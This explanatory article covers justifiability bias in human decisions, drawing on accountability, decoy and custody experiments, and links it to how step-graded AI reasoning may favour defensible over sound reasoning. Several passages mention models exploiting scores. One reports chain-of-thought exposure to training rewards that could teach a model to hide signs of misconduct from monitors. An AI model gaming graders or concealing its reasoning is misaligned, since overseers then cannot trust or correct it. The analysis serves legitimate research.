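# Justifiability bias: how having to defend a judgment changes it, in people and in graded AI reasoning

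## Accountability and the grading of AI reasoning

Justifiability bias is a shift in judgment towards what is easier to defend to an audience, beyond what its merits warrant. The name is not an established technical term, but psychologists have studied for decades how people judge when they expect to explain themselves. A similar worry now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers train some systems by grading the reasoning those systems write.

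Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked managers in a large German public administration about "defensive" decisions, in which a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses the second-best for self-protection. One manager, under pressure from superiors, offered a post to an internal applicant despite being fairly confident that a better-qualified outsider would do a better job. The title stands for "cover your ass", and Artinger and colleagues give a purer example of this in managers who have already made up their minds but hire a consulting firm anyway, so that the consultants can take the blame if things go badly.

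In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people grade a language model's solutions to math problems line by line. A line avoided a negative mark only if it was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contained only computations that a reader could easily verify. Read literally, this rule gives a correct line with a hard calculation the same mark as a blunder. The obvious reason for the rule is that labellers cannot vouch for what they cannot check. But if a developer then trains a model to earn good marks of this kind, the training will partly reward lines for being easy to check.

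### Answering for the process and for the outcome

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgments or actions to someone else. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) treat it as a set of variables: who answers to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. In their example, an intelligence analyst may or may not know the views of the person they report to, and that person may or may not tolerate dissent. Any of these differences can affect what the analyst claims to think, and some can affect how the analyst actually thinks. This is partly why accountability sometimes improves judgment and sometimes harms it.

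Process accountability means that people answer for how they reached a judgment. A driving examiner, for example, checks whether a learner uses the mirrors and signals, and can fail one who finishes the test without an accident. Outcome accountability means that people answer for how things turned out. A courier whose employer counts only the parcels that arrive on time can choose any route.

Intelligence agencies could judge analysts by how they reason or by whether their forecasts come true. A 2007 directive for American agencies, which Tetlock and Mellers quote, leans towards process accountability, asking analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty properly and argue logically. Defenders of this approach object that judging analysts by outcomes is unfair, because events outside their control can make a good forecast turn out wrong or a bad one turn out right,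 and that people can game outcome measures too. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next, shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance.

The complaint that matters most for AI comes from defenders of outcome accountability. They argue that rules about process can become ritual, and that analysts can spend their effort convincing superiors of their rigour instead of trying to understand the world.

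### How a model's reasoning gets a score

A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. It can answer a problem immediately, or first write intermediate steps and then an answer that builds on them. These steps are its written reasoning, or chain of thought. They are text like any other output, and they may match the computation inside the model closely or only loosely.

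Reinforcement learning is the procedure that turns a score into a change in the model. The model makes several attempts at a problem, something scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring text becomes more probable and low-scoring text less so. In one widely used version, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out, the program compares each attempt with the others in its group:

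advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model makes four attempts and only one succeeds, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. These numbers set the direction and strength of the adjustment. The quality of an attempt affects the calculation only through its score, so if a muddled attempt and a careful one both score 1, training reinforces both.

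So a great deal depends on what the score measures. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) distinguish outcome-based feedback, which applies only to the final result, from process-based feedback, which applies to every step, including the last. Step-level supervision, which many researchers call process supervision, uses scores on individual steps to train a model or select its output.

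To see the difference, suppose a model is asked for the length of the fence around a square garden with sides of 4 metres, and it writes the three steps below. The right answer is 16 metres.

| Step | Written reasoning | Scoring the final answer only | Scoring each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fence runs all the way round a square with sides of 4 metres. | no score | correct |
| 2 | Its length is the side multiplied by the side. | no score | wrong |
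| 3 | 4 × 4 = 16, so the fence is 16 metres long. | 1, since 16 is the right answer | wrong, since it builds on step 2 |

Step 2 calculates the area of the garden instead of the length of the fence. Both come to 16 because the garden is a square with 4-metre sides. With 5-metre sides, the same method would give 25, but the right answer would be 20. A check on the final answer alone accepts the solution anyway. This is a false positive, a wrong step or solution that the grader accepts, and reinforcement learning on this score would make the faulty method more likely next time. An analyst who is careless with the evidence but reaches the right conclusion by luck is in the same position.

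Scoring by steps catches the mistake and shows where it is. The last column follows the convention of Uesato and colleagues, whose annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, after which every later step also counted as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first bad step. They also argued that step-level supervision should be safer because it directly rewards a model for following a chain of thought that humans endorse, whereas a model trained on outcomes may learn to exploit the score. This is a good argument, but it relies on human endorsement, which tracks sound reasoning only as well as the people giving it can recognise such reasoning.

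### Who the graders are

A grader is a person or model that scores reasoning or answers so that a developer can use the scores to train a model or select its output. Developers often do not need a grader for final answers, because a short program can compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the availability of such automatic checks is one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024–2026, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Individual reasoning steps are harder to check, because outside formal proofs and some kinds of code, there is rarely a program that can tell whether a sentence in the middle of an argument is right.

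At first people graded the steps, but human graders are slow and expensive. The usual substitute is a process reward model, which learns from labelled examples to score reasoning steps. The version that Lightman and colleagues built estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the score of a whole solution is the product of these estimates. In the garden fence example, if the model gives the three steps 0.99, 0.2 and 0.9 (the numbers are invented), the solution scores about 0.18 and probably ranks below a better one. If the model misses the problem in step 2 and gives it 0.9, the same solution scores about 0.80. Process reward models do make errors of this sort.

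When no suitable process reward model exists, developers can use a general language model as a judge, often with a written list of criteria. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) describes such judges as a flexible alternative, especially in open-ended tasks for AI agents (systems that act using tools or software), where progress is hard to define in advance.

A process reward model also needs labels to learn from, and these come from several places:

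- **People** read the steps and mark them. Their instructions differ in ways that could matter. The annotators of Uesato and colleagues had a reference solution beside them, while those of Lightman and colleagues had only the final answer, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route.
- **Sampled continuations** replace the reader with a count. A method called Math-Shepherd, as Yang and colleagues describe it, stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it many times over, and gives the step the fraction of endings that reach the right answer.
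- **Formal tools** such as proof checkers can supply accurate labels where someone can translate the reasoning into a formal language. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, list this among the automatic methods, along with mixed schemes that start from a few human labels and expand them by machine.
- **Signals from inside a model** are a newer source. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, work with models that send each piece of text through a few of many specialised sub-networks, and they treat the pattern of that routing as a measure of confidence in a step.

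Counting continuations measures how often a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is correct, though it sounds more objective than asking a person. After the faulty step 2 in the fence problem, most continuations would multiply 4 by 4 and get 16. If seven out of eight did, the wrong step would score 0.875. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that such estimates can diverge from a step's actual correctness, and that they take a lot of computing power.

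### Where step grades go in 2026

Deng and colleagues name four uses of process reward models: checking reasoning, guiding a search while a model works on a problem, self-correction and reinforcement learning. The first three leave the model unchanged. For example, a developer might generate a hundred solutions and keep the one with the highest score, or find the weakest step in a solution and have the model redo everything from there. Reinforcement learning changes what the model tends to write. All four uses favour reasoning that scores well, but a bad grade in the first three spoils one answer, while a bad grade in training can affect answers to problems the grader never saw.

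The method in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* falls between rewarding each step and ignoring the steps. It uses step scores only to decide where to make further attempts, and the reward still depends on the outcome.

Step grading was first applied to mathematics, which remains its best-studied use. Zheng and colleagues also list code, translation, reasoning about images, robotics, medicine, finance and agents that navigate websites. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) extends step grading to agents in live use, inferring the quality of an action from what happens next. Step grading is still not the standard way to train a reasoning model, and much of that training uses automatic checks of the final answer wherever they are available.

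Developers can also grade reasoning without meaning to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the AI company Anthropic found a technical error that had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, which assigns scores during training. The error affected its model Claude Mythos and had gone unnoticed while Anthropic trained two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This is a problem because some developers read written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and a score that depends on the text may teach a model to leave those signs out.

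### Sound and defensible

Reasoning is sound if it supports its conclusion and defensible if its audience would accept it. Good graders usually make the two coincide, but reasoning can have either quality without the other.

| | Defensible | Indefensible |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | "The garden has four sides of 4 metres, so the fence is 16 metres long." | A correct proof rests on a long calculation that the grader cannot follow and so rejects. |
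| **Unsound** | A tidy piece of algebra divides by zero in a line that the grader skims. | "The garden has four sides of 4 metres, so the fence is 9 metres long." |

Defensibility, unlike soundness, depends on who is reading. A specialist with enough time to check the long calculation might accept it, and a more careful grader would catch the division by zero. Better graders therefore leave fewer cases of reasoning that is sound but indefensible or unsound but defensible, and a grader who never erred would leave none. Existing graders do err, which raises the question of whether grading an AI system's reasoning step by step selects for reasoning that looks defensible to the grader over reasoning that is sound. Having to justify a judgment can similarly push people towards whatever they can most easily defend.

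## Choosing what is easiest to justify

People who have to defend a choice usually care both about how good an option is and about how the choice will look when someone questions it. A simple model adds the two together. The chooser picks the option with the highest value of

V + wJ

Here V is the option's value to the chooser, leaving aside any need to defend it, J is how easy the option is to defend to the audience, and w is how much weight the chooser gives the audience. When w = 0, the chooser considers only V. Justifiability bias is the difference between what a person would choose at w = 0 and what they choose at their actual w.

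The German manager who preferred an outside applicant but appointed an internal one fits this model. Suppose the manager rates the outside applicant 8 for value and 3 for ease of defence, and the internal applicant 6 for value and 7 for ease of defence (the numbers are invented).

| Weight of the audience (w) | Outsider | Internal applicant | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | outsider |
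| 0.25 | 8.75 | 7.75 | outsider |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | a tie |
| 1 | 11 | 13 | internal applicant |

The manager's opinion of the two people is the same in every row. Only the weight of the audience changes, and above 0.5 the weaker applicant gets the job. In general, an option B that is easier to defend overtakes a better option A when

w × (J of B − J of A) > V of A − V of B

which in this case means w × 4 > 2. The inequality also limits the damage, because the chooser never gives up more value than w times the difference in ease of defence. A light audience therefore decides only close calls, while a heavy one can push through an option that is clearly worse. And if J always rose in step with V, the best option would also be the easiest to defend and would win at every w. Pressure to justify causes a bias only where the good option and the defensible option come apart.

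This bias can be reasonable from the chooser's point of view. A manager who could lose their job over an appointment that goes wrong has a sensible reason to care about J, but the organisation still ends up with the weaker applicant.

Conformity can look similar, but it depends on knowing what the audience thinks. If the manager knows that the director likes the internal applicant and appoints that applicant to please the director, that is conformity. Justifiability bias can occur even when the manager doesn't know whom the director prefers. It may be stronger then. Simonson (1989) argued in *Choice Based on Reasons* that people who are unsure of their evaluators' tastes look for reasons that will hold up whatever those tastes are.

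Defending a decision already made is also different, because the choice comes first. The managers who hired consultants after making up their minds were buying a better defence of their choice. Explaining a good decision well is not a bias either. A manager who appoints the outsider on merit and then writes a persuasive memo explaining why has raised J without reducing V.

It is usually impossible to tell these apart from one decision, since the memo might read the same in every case. Justifiability bias is the case where the choice itself would have been different without the need to defend it.

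### Can reasons be separated from value?

The model adds ease of defence to a value that the chooser already knows. Psychologists who study reason-based choice suggest that people often don't know such a value. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed that decision makers often look for and construct reasons to resolve a conflict between options and to justify the choice to themselves and others. On this view, a person picks the option with the best available reasons instead of the one with the highest overall value.

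Simonson himself raised an obvious objection. If someone buys a loaf of bread because it tastes good, an economist can say that the taste makes it more valuable to the buyer, and a psychologist can say that the taste makes it easier to justify. The second explanation adds nothing to the first. Worse, people can nearly always find a reason for a choice afterwards, so the claim that they choose what has the best reasons could be true of any behaviour. Anyone who infers J from people's choices can make the model V + wJ fit every possible result.

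Simonson replied that some reasons have nothing to do with an option's own value. A buyer choosing between two cameras has an extra reason to give for one of them if the shop also sells a third camera that is worse than it on every point. In experiments, adding such a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. Most theories of choice treat the relations among the options as irrelevant, but a fixed value for each camera cannot explain this change.

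Simonson also saw that explaining an effect other researchers had already found was a weak test, since the explanation came after the fact. As a better test, he used the idea that people choose what they can justify to predict a new effect, in which an option would be chosen more often when it became the compromise in a set.

This reply seems right to me only in part if "reasons" is meant to cover all decisions, and Simonson did not claim that much.

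He thought the approach worked when the problem was simple enough for a researcher to list every reason that might count, and when people had trouble deciding what they preferred from the features alone. It therefore doesn't suit a hiring decision, which involves too many possible reasons to list, or a choice of bread by someone who already knows which one they like. The theory makes its firmest predictions about close calls between a few simple options, and psychologists have mostly tested it on those.

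### The parent who wins and loses custody

Eldar Shafir published the best-known experiment in 1993. Participants imagined serving on the jury in a custody case after a messy divorce, knowing only a few facts about each parent.

| | Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | average | above average |
| Relationship with the child | reasonable rapport | very close |
| Social life | relatively stable | extremely active |
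| Work | average working hours | lots of work-related travel |
| Health | average | minor health problems |

Half of Shafir's 170 participants decided which parent should be awarded custody, and the other half decided which parent should be denied it. With only two parents, these are the same decision, so if the two groups are similar, the percentage awarding custody to Parent B and the percentage denying it to Parent B should add up to about 100%. They added up to 119%, because 64% of the first group awarded custody to Parent B and 55% of the second group denied it.

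Shafir's explanation was that people look for reasons that suit the question, whether that is whom to award custody or whom to deny it. Parent B offers the best reasons for both decisions, with a close relationship and good income in favor of custody and travel and health problems against it. Parent A is bland and offers few reasons for either.

This experiment partly answers the circularity objection. Shafir had tested beforehand how positive or negative people found each attribute, so he did not have to infer the reasons from the choices. Also, a fixed value for each parent cannot produce a total of 119%, whatever those values are.

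But the original problem no longer gives this result. Many Labs 2, a large collaboration that repeated psychology experiments in several countries, gave the problem to thousands of people and found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) then tested 1,026 people on all eight of Shafir's problems, which also covered holidays, courses, lotteries, ice cream and voting. Two problems matched Shafir's results, two showed the opposite effect and four showed no effect.

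Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that people now saw the parents differently. They asked people to rate the attributes again and found that several of Parent A's, such as average working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child, now seemed quite positive, so Parent A was no longer bland. They then wrote a new version using attributes that people in 2022 rated as neutral for one parent and strongly mixed for the other, and the original pattern returned.

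| Version of the custody problem | People | Awarded to the mixed parent | Denied to the mixed parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir's original | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Same wording, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 1,026 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% |
| New attributes, Shafir and Cheek | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128% |

A second new version, which kept the original description of Parent B and gave it to 564 people, produced a total of 119%.

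Shafir and Cheek rated the attributes and registered their plans before running the new versions, which makes this harder to dismiss as an excuse for a failed replication. They also reported that the original wording had failed when they tried it themselves. The effect seems to be real when one option is truly mixed and the other truly bland. It is unclear how often real choices look like that, and the failures on the other problems suggest that the effect is less general than it seemed in 1993.

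A simpler explanation is that some people misread "deny" as "award". This would push the total above 100% for any parent whom most people favour, and Shafir and Cheek accept that such errors contribute to such results. But errors alone are unlikely to explain the new custody result. If 71% of people really favour the mixed parent, about two-thirds of the second group would have had to misread the question for 57% to deny that parent custody.

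Justification plays a different part in a rival explanation, the accentuation hypothesis. Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997 that people feel more need to justify choosing an option than rejecting one, so the differences between options count for more when they choose. Choosing would then especially help an option that is better overall and hurt one that is worse.

Some of Chandrashekar and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In one lottery problem, 81.7% of people chose the mixed lottery when asked to choose, while 68.7% kept it when asked to give one up. In the voting problem, where the mixed candidate was unpopular, only 9.3% voted for that candidate, but 29.1% spared them when asked to vote against someone. Chandrashekar and colleagues concluded that their data supported accentuation, and a later commentary, *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than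 compatibility*, also supports it. Shafir and Cheek object that attributes whose meaning has changed are a poor basis for testing either theory.

Whether Shafir or Wedell is right matters less for justifiability bias than for the psychology of choosing and rejecting. In Shafir's account, being asked to choose rather than reject changes which reasons people look for, while in Wedell's it changes how much they need reasons, which is close to a change in w.

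### A holiday that needs a reason

In another experiment, Amos Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a tough qualifying exam at the end of a tiring term and were offered a very cheap five-day holiday in Hawaii. They could buy it, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for two days. Some students read that they had passed, some that they had failed, and some that they did not yet know their result.

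*Classical Logical versus Quantum Conceptual Thought* (2008) reports that 54% of students who had passed bought the holiday, as did 57% of those who had failed, but only 32% of those who did not know their result. This is odd, because a student who would go in either case gains nothing by paying to wait for the result. It appears to break what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, which says that if you prefer an option whether or not an event happens, you should also prefer it when you don't know whether the event happens.

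Tversky and Shafir's explanation, quoted in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), is again about reasons. The holiday is a reward for a student who has passed, and a consolation and a chance to recover before trying again for one who has failed. Both are good reasons to go, but a student still waiting for the result cannot honestly give either. Tversky and Shafir suggested in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992) that such a person may lack a clear reason to go and so may choose something else.

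These percentages don't establish that students wasted their $5. They come from different groups of students, and a student who would go only after passing is right to wait. Shares of 54% and 57% imply only that between 11% and 54% of students would go in either case. If the true figure were 25%, for example, then 32% buying without knowing the result would not violate any principle. The claim that students wasted their money depends on many of the same people being willing to go in both cases, which is plausible because the two shares are so similar.

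Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated the holiday problem and a gambling problem from the original paper with 890 people. The holiday effect replicated and was somewhat larger than in the original study, at 0.30 against 0.22 on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, according to FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. The gambling effect did not replicate.

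This experiment meets Simonson's standard less well than the custody problem does. Nobody measured whether students thought of the holiday as a reward or a consolation before seeing what they chose, so the explanation in terms of reasons fits the result but wasn't tested as a prediction. The students might instead have felt too anxious about the exam to plan a holiday.

Waiting for information can also change the decision that follows. *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (Shafir, 2003) describes an experiment with real money in which one player divided $10 and the other could accept the offer or leave both with nothing. When people learned at once that the offer was $2, 20% refused it. Others could first decide whether to wait and see if the offer was $2 or $5. More than 40% waited, and over 80% of those refused the $2 when it came, which raised refusals in the whole group to 35%.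 Each step is easy to defend, since it seems sensible to find out the offer and then act on it, yet together the steps led more people to refuse the same $2.

### Putting off a hard choice

If people need a reason to choose, they should tend to put off choices where the reasons conflict. Tversky and Shafir tested this with gambles. Participants looked through a list of 12 gambles and then saw two of them. They could choose one of the two, or first pay $1 to add a third drawn at random from the list. They then played their chosen gamble for real money.

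Some people saw a 65% chance of $15 beside a 30% chance of $35, so choosing between them meant weighing a higher chance against a bigger prize. Others saw the same 65% chance of $15 beside a 65% chance of $14, which is plainly worse. On average, people paid for another option 64% of the time when each gamble had an advantage and 40% of the time when one was plainly better.

People who choose by value should not behave like this. Both groups could choose the 65% chance of $15, so the first group's best gamble was at least as good as the second's. The first group therefore had, if anything, less to gain from looking further, but it lacked an easy argument for stopping.

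In a second experiment, 80 students earned $1.50 each for filling in a questionnaire. Half of them could swap the money for a metal pen worth a little over $2, and 25% (about 10 of 40) kept the money. The other half could swap it for either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens of similar price, and 53% (about 21 of 40) kept the money. Adding a second good offer apparently made the students less likely to accept any offer.

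Researchers have since run 40 direct and conceptual replications of this kind of experiment, with 26,703 people in total, and the results cast doubt on whether conflict reliably makes people put off a choice. The two original experiments are therefore weak evidence, even though the argument behind them is appealing.

Shafir also describes a related experiment with doctors, who could not postpone the choice. Neurologists and neurosurgeons had to say which patient should go first for surgery on an artery in the neck. When the patients were a woman in her early fifties and a man in his seventies, 38% of the doctors put the man first. When there was also a second woman, very similar to the first, 58% did. If the doctors had been ranking the patients by need, adding the second woman could not have made them more likely to put the man first. But a doctor who picks one of two nearly identical women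 has to explain why the other must wait, and picking the man avoids having to do so.

This is perhaps the clearest case here of a choice that is easier to defend but no better. The reason for the choice comes from the relation between the two women, as Simonson's reply requires, and nothing about the man has changed.

Leaving things as they are often needs no explanation either. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both offered drivers cheaper car insurance in return for a limited right to sue. In New Jersey, where drivers had to ask for the full right, about 20% did so. In Pennsylvania, where they had it unless they gave it up, about 75% kept it. Shafir attributes such results partly to the extra justification people need to depart from the status quo, though he adds that people also dislike losing what they have. Many drivers may never have thought about the choice, so the insurance figures are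 a much less direct test than the doctors' choices.

### Breaking a tie

When two options seem equally good, people tend to choose the one that is better on the more important attribute. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1975 that they do so because this choice is easy to justify, and Simonson took up his idea.

Suppose someone is choosing between two flats, one cheaper and the other brighter. Rent matters more to them than light, but they find the flats equally attractive overall, so tossing a coin would be a fair way to choose. The cheaper flat is easier to defend, though, because "rent matters most to me, and this one is cheaper" is a complete defence. To defend the brighter flat, they would have to explain why the extra light is worth the extra rent, and someone else could easily disagree.

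In the model, V is the same for both flats, so even a tiny w decides the choice. This does no harm because the flats are equally good, but the same habit can lead to worse choices when the options are only nearly equal. An employer who always settles close calls by the more important qualification will sometimes turn down a candidate who is slightly better overall, and over many appointments these small errors will all favour candidates who are stronger on that qualification.

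Ties also help answer the circularity objection. If two options have equal value and people still consistently prefer one of them, the preference must come from something other than value. But this works only if the options really are equal. People who say that two flats are equally attractive may have underestimated how much they care about rent, in which case the cheaper flat was better for them all along and their choice reflected that.

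### Justifying a choice to oneself

The custody, holiday and pen experiments are evidence that reasons affect choices, but they do not show how much an audience adds, because they did not compare people who had to explain themselves with people who did not.

Simonson drew on earlier work in social psychology suggesting that people adopt other people's standards and apply them to their own decisions, so they may look for a justifiable choice even when no one is watching. They may also want reasons to satisfy themselves, because they expect to regret a choice they cannot explain or like to think of themselves as rational. If so, w is above zero even in private, and a real audience raises it further.

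Having to answer to a real audience might also make people more susceptible to reasoning that sounds plausible but is wrong. Tetlock and Mellers list this among the harmful effects of accountability, citing a 2003 study by Barber, Heath and Odean. The most direct test is to give everyone the same options and tell only some people that they will have to justify their choice, as Simonson did with decoys and compromises.

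## Decoys and middle options when choices must be defended

Suppose a shop sells two six-packs of beer. One costs $1.90 and has a quality rating of 65, and the other costs $2.80 and has a rating of 75. Some customers prefer the cheaper beer and others the better one. The shop then adds a third beer with a rating of 75 and a price of $3.10. Nobody should buy it, because the $2.80 beer is just as good and costs less. The third beer is a decoy because it is clearly worse than the $2.80 beer but not clearly worse than the $1.90 beer, which has a lower rating.

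Most theories of choice imply that the decoy cannot make the $2.80 beer more popular. They assume the regularity principle, which holds that adding an option to a set never increases the share of people who choose an option already in it. If P(x, S) is the share of people who choose x from a set S, and T is a larger set that contains S, then

P(x, T) ≤ P(x, S)

Adding a third beer may draw buyers away from the first two, but it should not make more people buy either of them. Someone who prefers the $1.90 beer to the $2.80 beer has no obvious reason to switch because a third beer is worse value than the $2.80 one.

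In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that people's choices break this rule. As Simonson describes their experiments, adding a decoy increased the share of choices that went to the option that beat it. This is called the attraction effect.

This might be reasonable in a real shop, because a customer who sees a beer of the same quality at $3.10 may conclude that $2.80 is a fair price. Simonson made that inference less useful in his experiments by telling people the range of prices and ratings across all brands on the market.

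### A reason that suits any audience

Without the decoy, someone who buys the $2.80 beer can argue that quality matters more than price, or that the extra quality is worth the extra 90 cents. A listener who cares more about money can reject both arguments.

The decoy gives the buyer a third argument, that the $2.80 beer is as good as the $3.10 beer and cheaper. Listeners can't dispute this, whatever their tastes, so it suits a buyer who doesn't know them well. Simonson also thought buyers might expect listeners to notice the same comparison and be impressed by it.

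But the argument only supports choosing the $2.80 beer over the $3.10 beer. It has no bearing on whether the $2.80 beer is better than the $1.90 one, which is the only difficult part of the decision. A person can use the argument to defend the whole choice, but it isn't a sound reason for that choice.

In the model V + wJ, the decoy raises J for the beer that beats it without changing V for either original beer. If decoys work this way, they should have more influence when w is higher. An experimenter can test this by giving some people an audience to raise w.

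### Beers and cars in front of the class

In Study 1, Simonson's main experiment, 372 marketing students at three American universities chose among products, each described by two numbers. Simonson promised half of the students complete confidentiality and told them not to write their names. He told the others that a booklet would list their choices under their names, that the class would evaluate these choices, and that they might have to justify them. These students also had to initial every page.

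Two of the products, beer and cars, were used to test the attraction effect. Some students saw only the two original options, some also saw a decoy that was worse than the first option, and some also saw a decoy that was worse than the second. The table gives each option's share in the two versions with a decoy.

| Option | Confidential, option beats decoy | Confidential, rival beats decoy | Accountable, option beats decoy | Accountable, rival beats decoy |
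|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, $1.90, quality 65 | 42% | 26% | 44% | 11% |
| Beer, $2.80, quality 75 | 67% | 57% | 87% | 53% |
| Car, 24 mpg, ride quality 83 | 59% | 29% | 65% | 17% |
| Car, 33 mpg, ride quality 73 | 69% | 31% | 83% | 34% |

The share of students choosing the $2.80 beer was higher when it beat the decoy than when its rival did, by 10 points among students promised confidentiality and 34 points among accountable students. The gap was wider under accountability for all four options, by 17.5 points on average. It is safer to count these as two independent results rather than four, because a student who chooses one beer cannot choose the other.

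The versions without a decoy allow a stricter test of regularity. Adding a decoy raised the share of students who chose the option that beat it by an average of about 9 percentage points when their choices were confidential and about 20 points, roughly twice as much, when they were accountable.

Carelessness explains little of the difference. Judging from the percentages, about 5% of students whose choices were confidential chose the decoy, compared with 1% or 2% of accountable students. Leaving out everyone who chose the decoy narrows the average difference only from 17.5 points to about 16.

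Accountable students also seem to have guessed at what their classmates would admire. Without a decoy, 73% of them chose the better beer, compared with 64% of students whose choices were confidential. When the decoy was worse than the cheap beer, the cheap beer's share was almost the same in both groups, at 44% and 42%. Simonson took this as a sign that guessing an audience's tastes can weaken a decoy's pull, but the decoy still raised the cheap beer's share more among accountable students, because they had started at 27% and the confidential group at 36%.

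Simonson then ran a regression that controlled for how important each student had said the two features were. In odds terms, an option that beat a decoy was about 3 times as likely to be chosen as an otherwise equally attractive rival among students whose choices were confidential, and about 5 times as likely among accountable students. The attraction effect was very clear (t = 9.0), but the difference between the groups was much less certain (t = 2.3). The regression also treated each student's several choices as separate observations, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

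However, the pressure to justify choices was mild. When asked afterwards how much they had expected to justify their choices to the class, accountable students averaged 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.2 for the others. People who are sure that someone will question them might react more strongly. A pilot study with 147 students had also found a stronger attraction effect under accountability.

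### What students expected to be criticised for

If justification explains these choices, people should find the favoured option easier to justify. In Study 2, Simonson asked 100 psychology students to rate how likely each choice was to attract criticism from the marketing class and how hard it would be to justify.

An option might be easy to justify just because it is good, so he also had the students judge the same options with the decoy removed. After he controlled for those judgments, options that beat a decoy still seemed easier to justify and less likely to attract criticism. This matters for the circularity objection to reason-based choice because J here comes from people who were not making the choices.

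In Study 3, Simonson asked graduate students to think aloud as they chose. One student, who was comparing supermarkets, had said beforehand that distance mattered far more than variety, rating them 10 and 4. The student first picked the nearest supermarket, then switched to another after noticing that it beat a third on both variety and distance, despite having learned nothing new about the nearest one.

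Simonson's study covered 82 decisions by 21 students. In 68 of them the student chose the option that beat the decoy, and in 27 of those 68 the student had begun by saying that one feature mattered more. The decoy seems most likely to have affected the other 41. Those decisions tended to be long and hesitant, and only 39% of them agreed with the student's earlier importance ratings, compared with more than 80% of all other decisions. Simonson concluded that people use the decoy to break a tie after weighing the features hasn't settled the choice, and not to avoid thinking.

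If so, thinking longer does not protect people against decoys. But the evidence is only a correlation, and difficult choices may make people both deliberate longer and look for any reason to stop deliberating. The students in this study were not accountable to a class either, so it shows how people use the argument but not how an audience changes that use.

### The safety of the middle option

Simonson also predicted the compromise effect, in which an option is chosen more often when it becomes the middle one, even if it isn't clearly better than any other option. Someone who buys the middle option can point out that it offers some of both features and can't be very far from anyone's taste.

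In Study 1, for example, one television cost $350 and had a picture quality of 85, while another cost $299 and had a picture quality of 80. Adding an excellent television at $503 made the $350 one the compromise, while adding a poor one at $146 made the $299 one the compromise. The $299 television's share was 48% when it was in the middle and 23% when it was not. The $350 television's share was 51% in the middle and 43% otherwise.

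Across five products, options gained 17.5 points on average from being in the middle. Adding an unavailable option can also produce this effect by putting another option in the middle. Half the students chose a flat 6 miles away over a nicer one 11 miles away, but 66% did so when the list also showed a shabbier flat 1 mile away that was no longer available.

This successful prediction is good evidence that relations between options affect choices, but the evidence that an audience matters is much weaker. In Study 1, accountability increased the compromise effect by an average of only 2.6 points, which could easily be chance. The increase came from two brands of mouthwash, for which the effect grew by 24 and 15 points. For the other nine options, it shrank slightly on average.

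Simonson suggested that accountability had been too weak at two of the three universities. At his own university, where students took the threat of evaluation more seriously, accountability strengthened the compromise effect significantly, as it had in the pilot. He may be right, but he separated the universities after seeing the overall result, so the finding is less convincing than a planned comparison would be.

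Study 2 suggests another reason. Students expected a middle option to attract less criticism, but they did not find it significantly easier to justify. Of the 100 students, 65 said they would be more likely to criticise a student who tends to avoid middle options, and 35 said they would be more likely to criticise one who tends to choose them. Their complaints about the student who chooses middle options included being "wishy washy" and settling for mediocrity.

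An option can be easy to defend because there is a good argument for it or because it is unlikely to be challenged. An option that beats a decoy has both advantages, while a compromise seems to have only the second. The J in the model combines the two, but an audience does not necessarily make both more appealing.

### Later experiments with an audience

*Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions* (Slaughter, Bagger and Li, 2006) tested decoys in hiring. Participants acted as managers choosing a salesperson for a retail company, some alone and some in groups. The decoy affected both individuals and groups, but only when they knew they would have to justify how they reached their decision. This is a stronger result than Simonson's, since decoys also affected private choices in his experiments.

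Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, got a more ambiguous result. They asked 242 business students either to choose a job for themselves or to recommend a candidate for plant manager. Each student saw two good options and a decoy. The decoy made one option look better for half of each group and the other option look better for the rest, so without an attraction effect about 50% should have chosen the option their decoy favoured.

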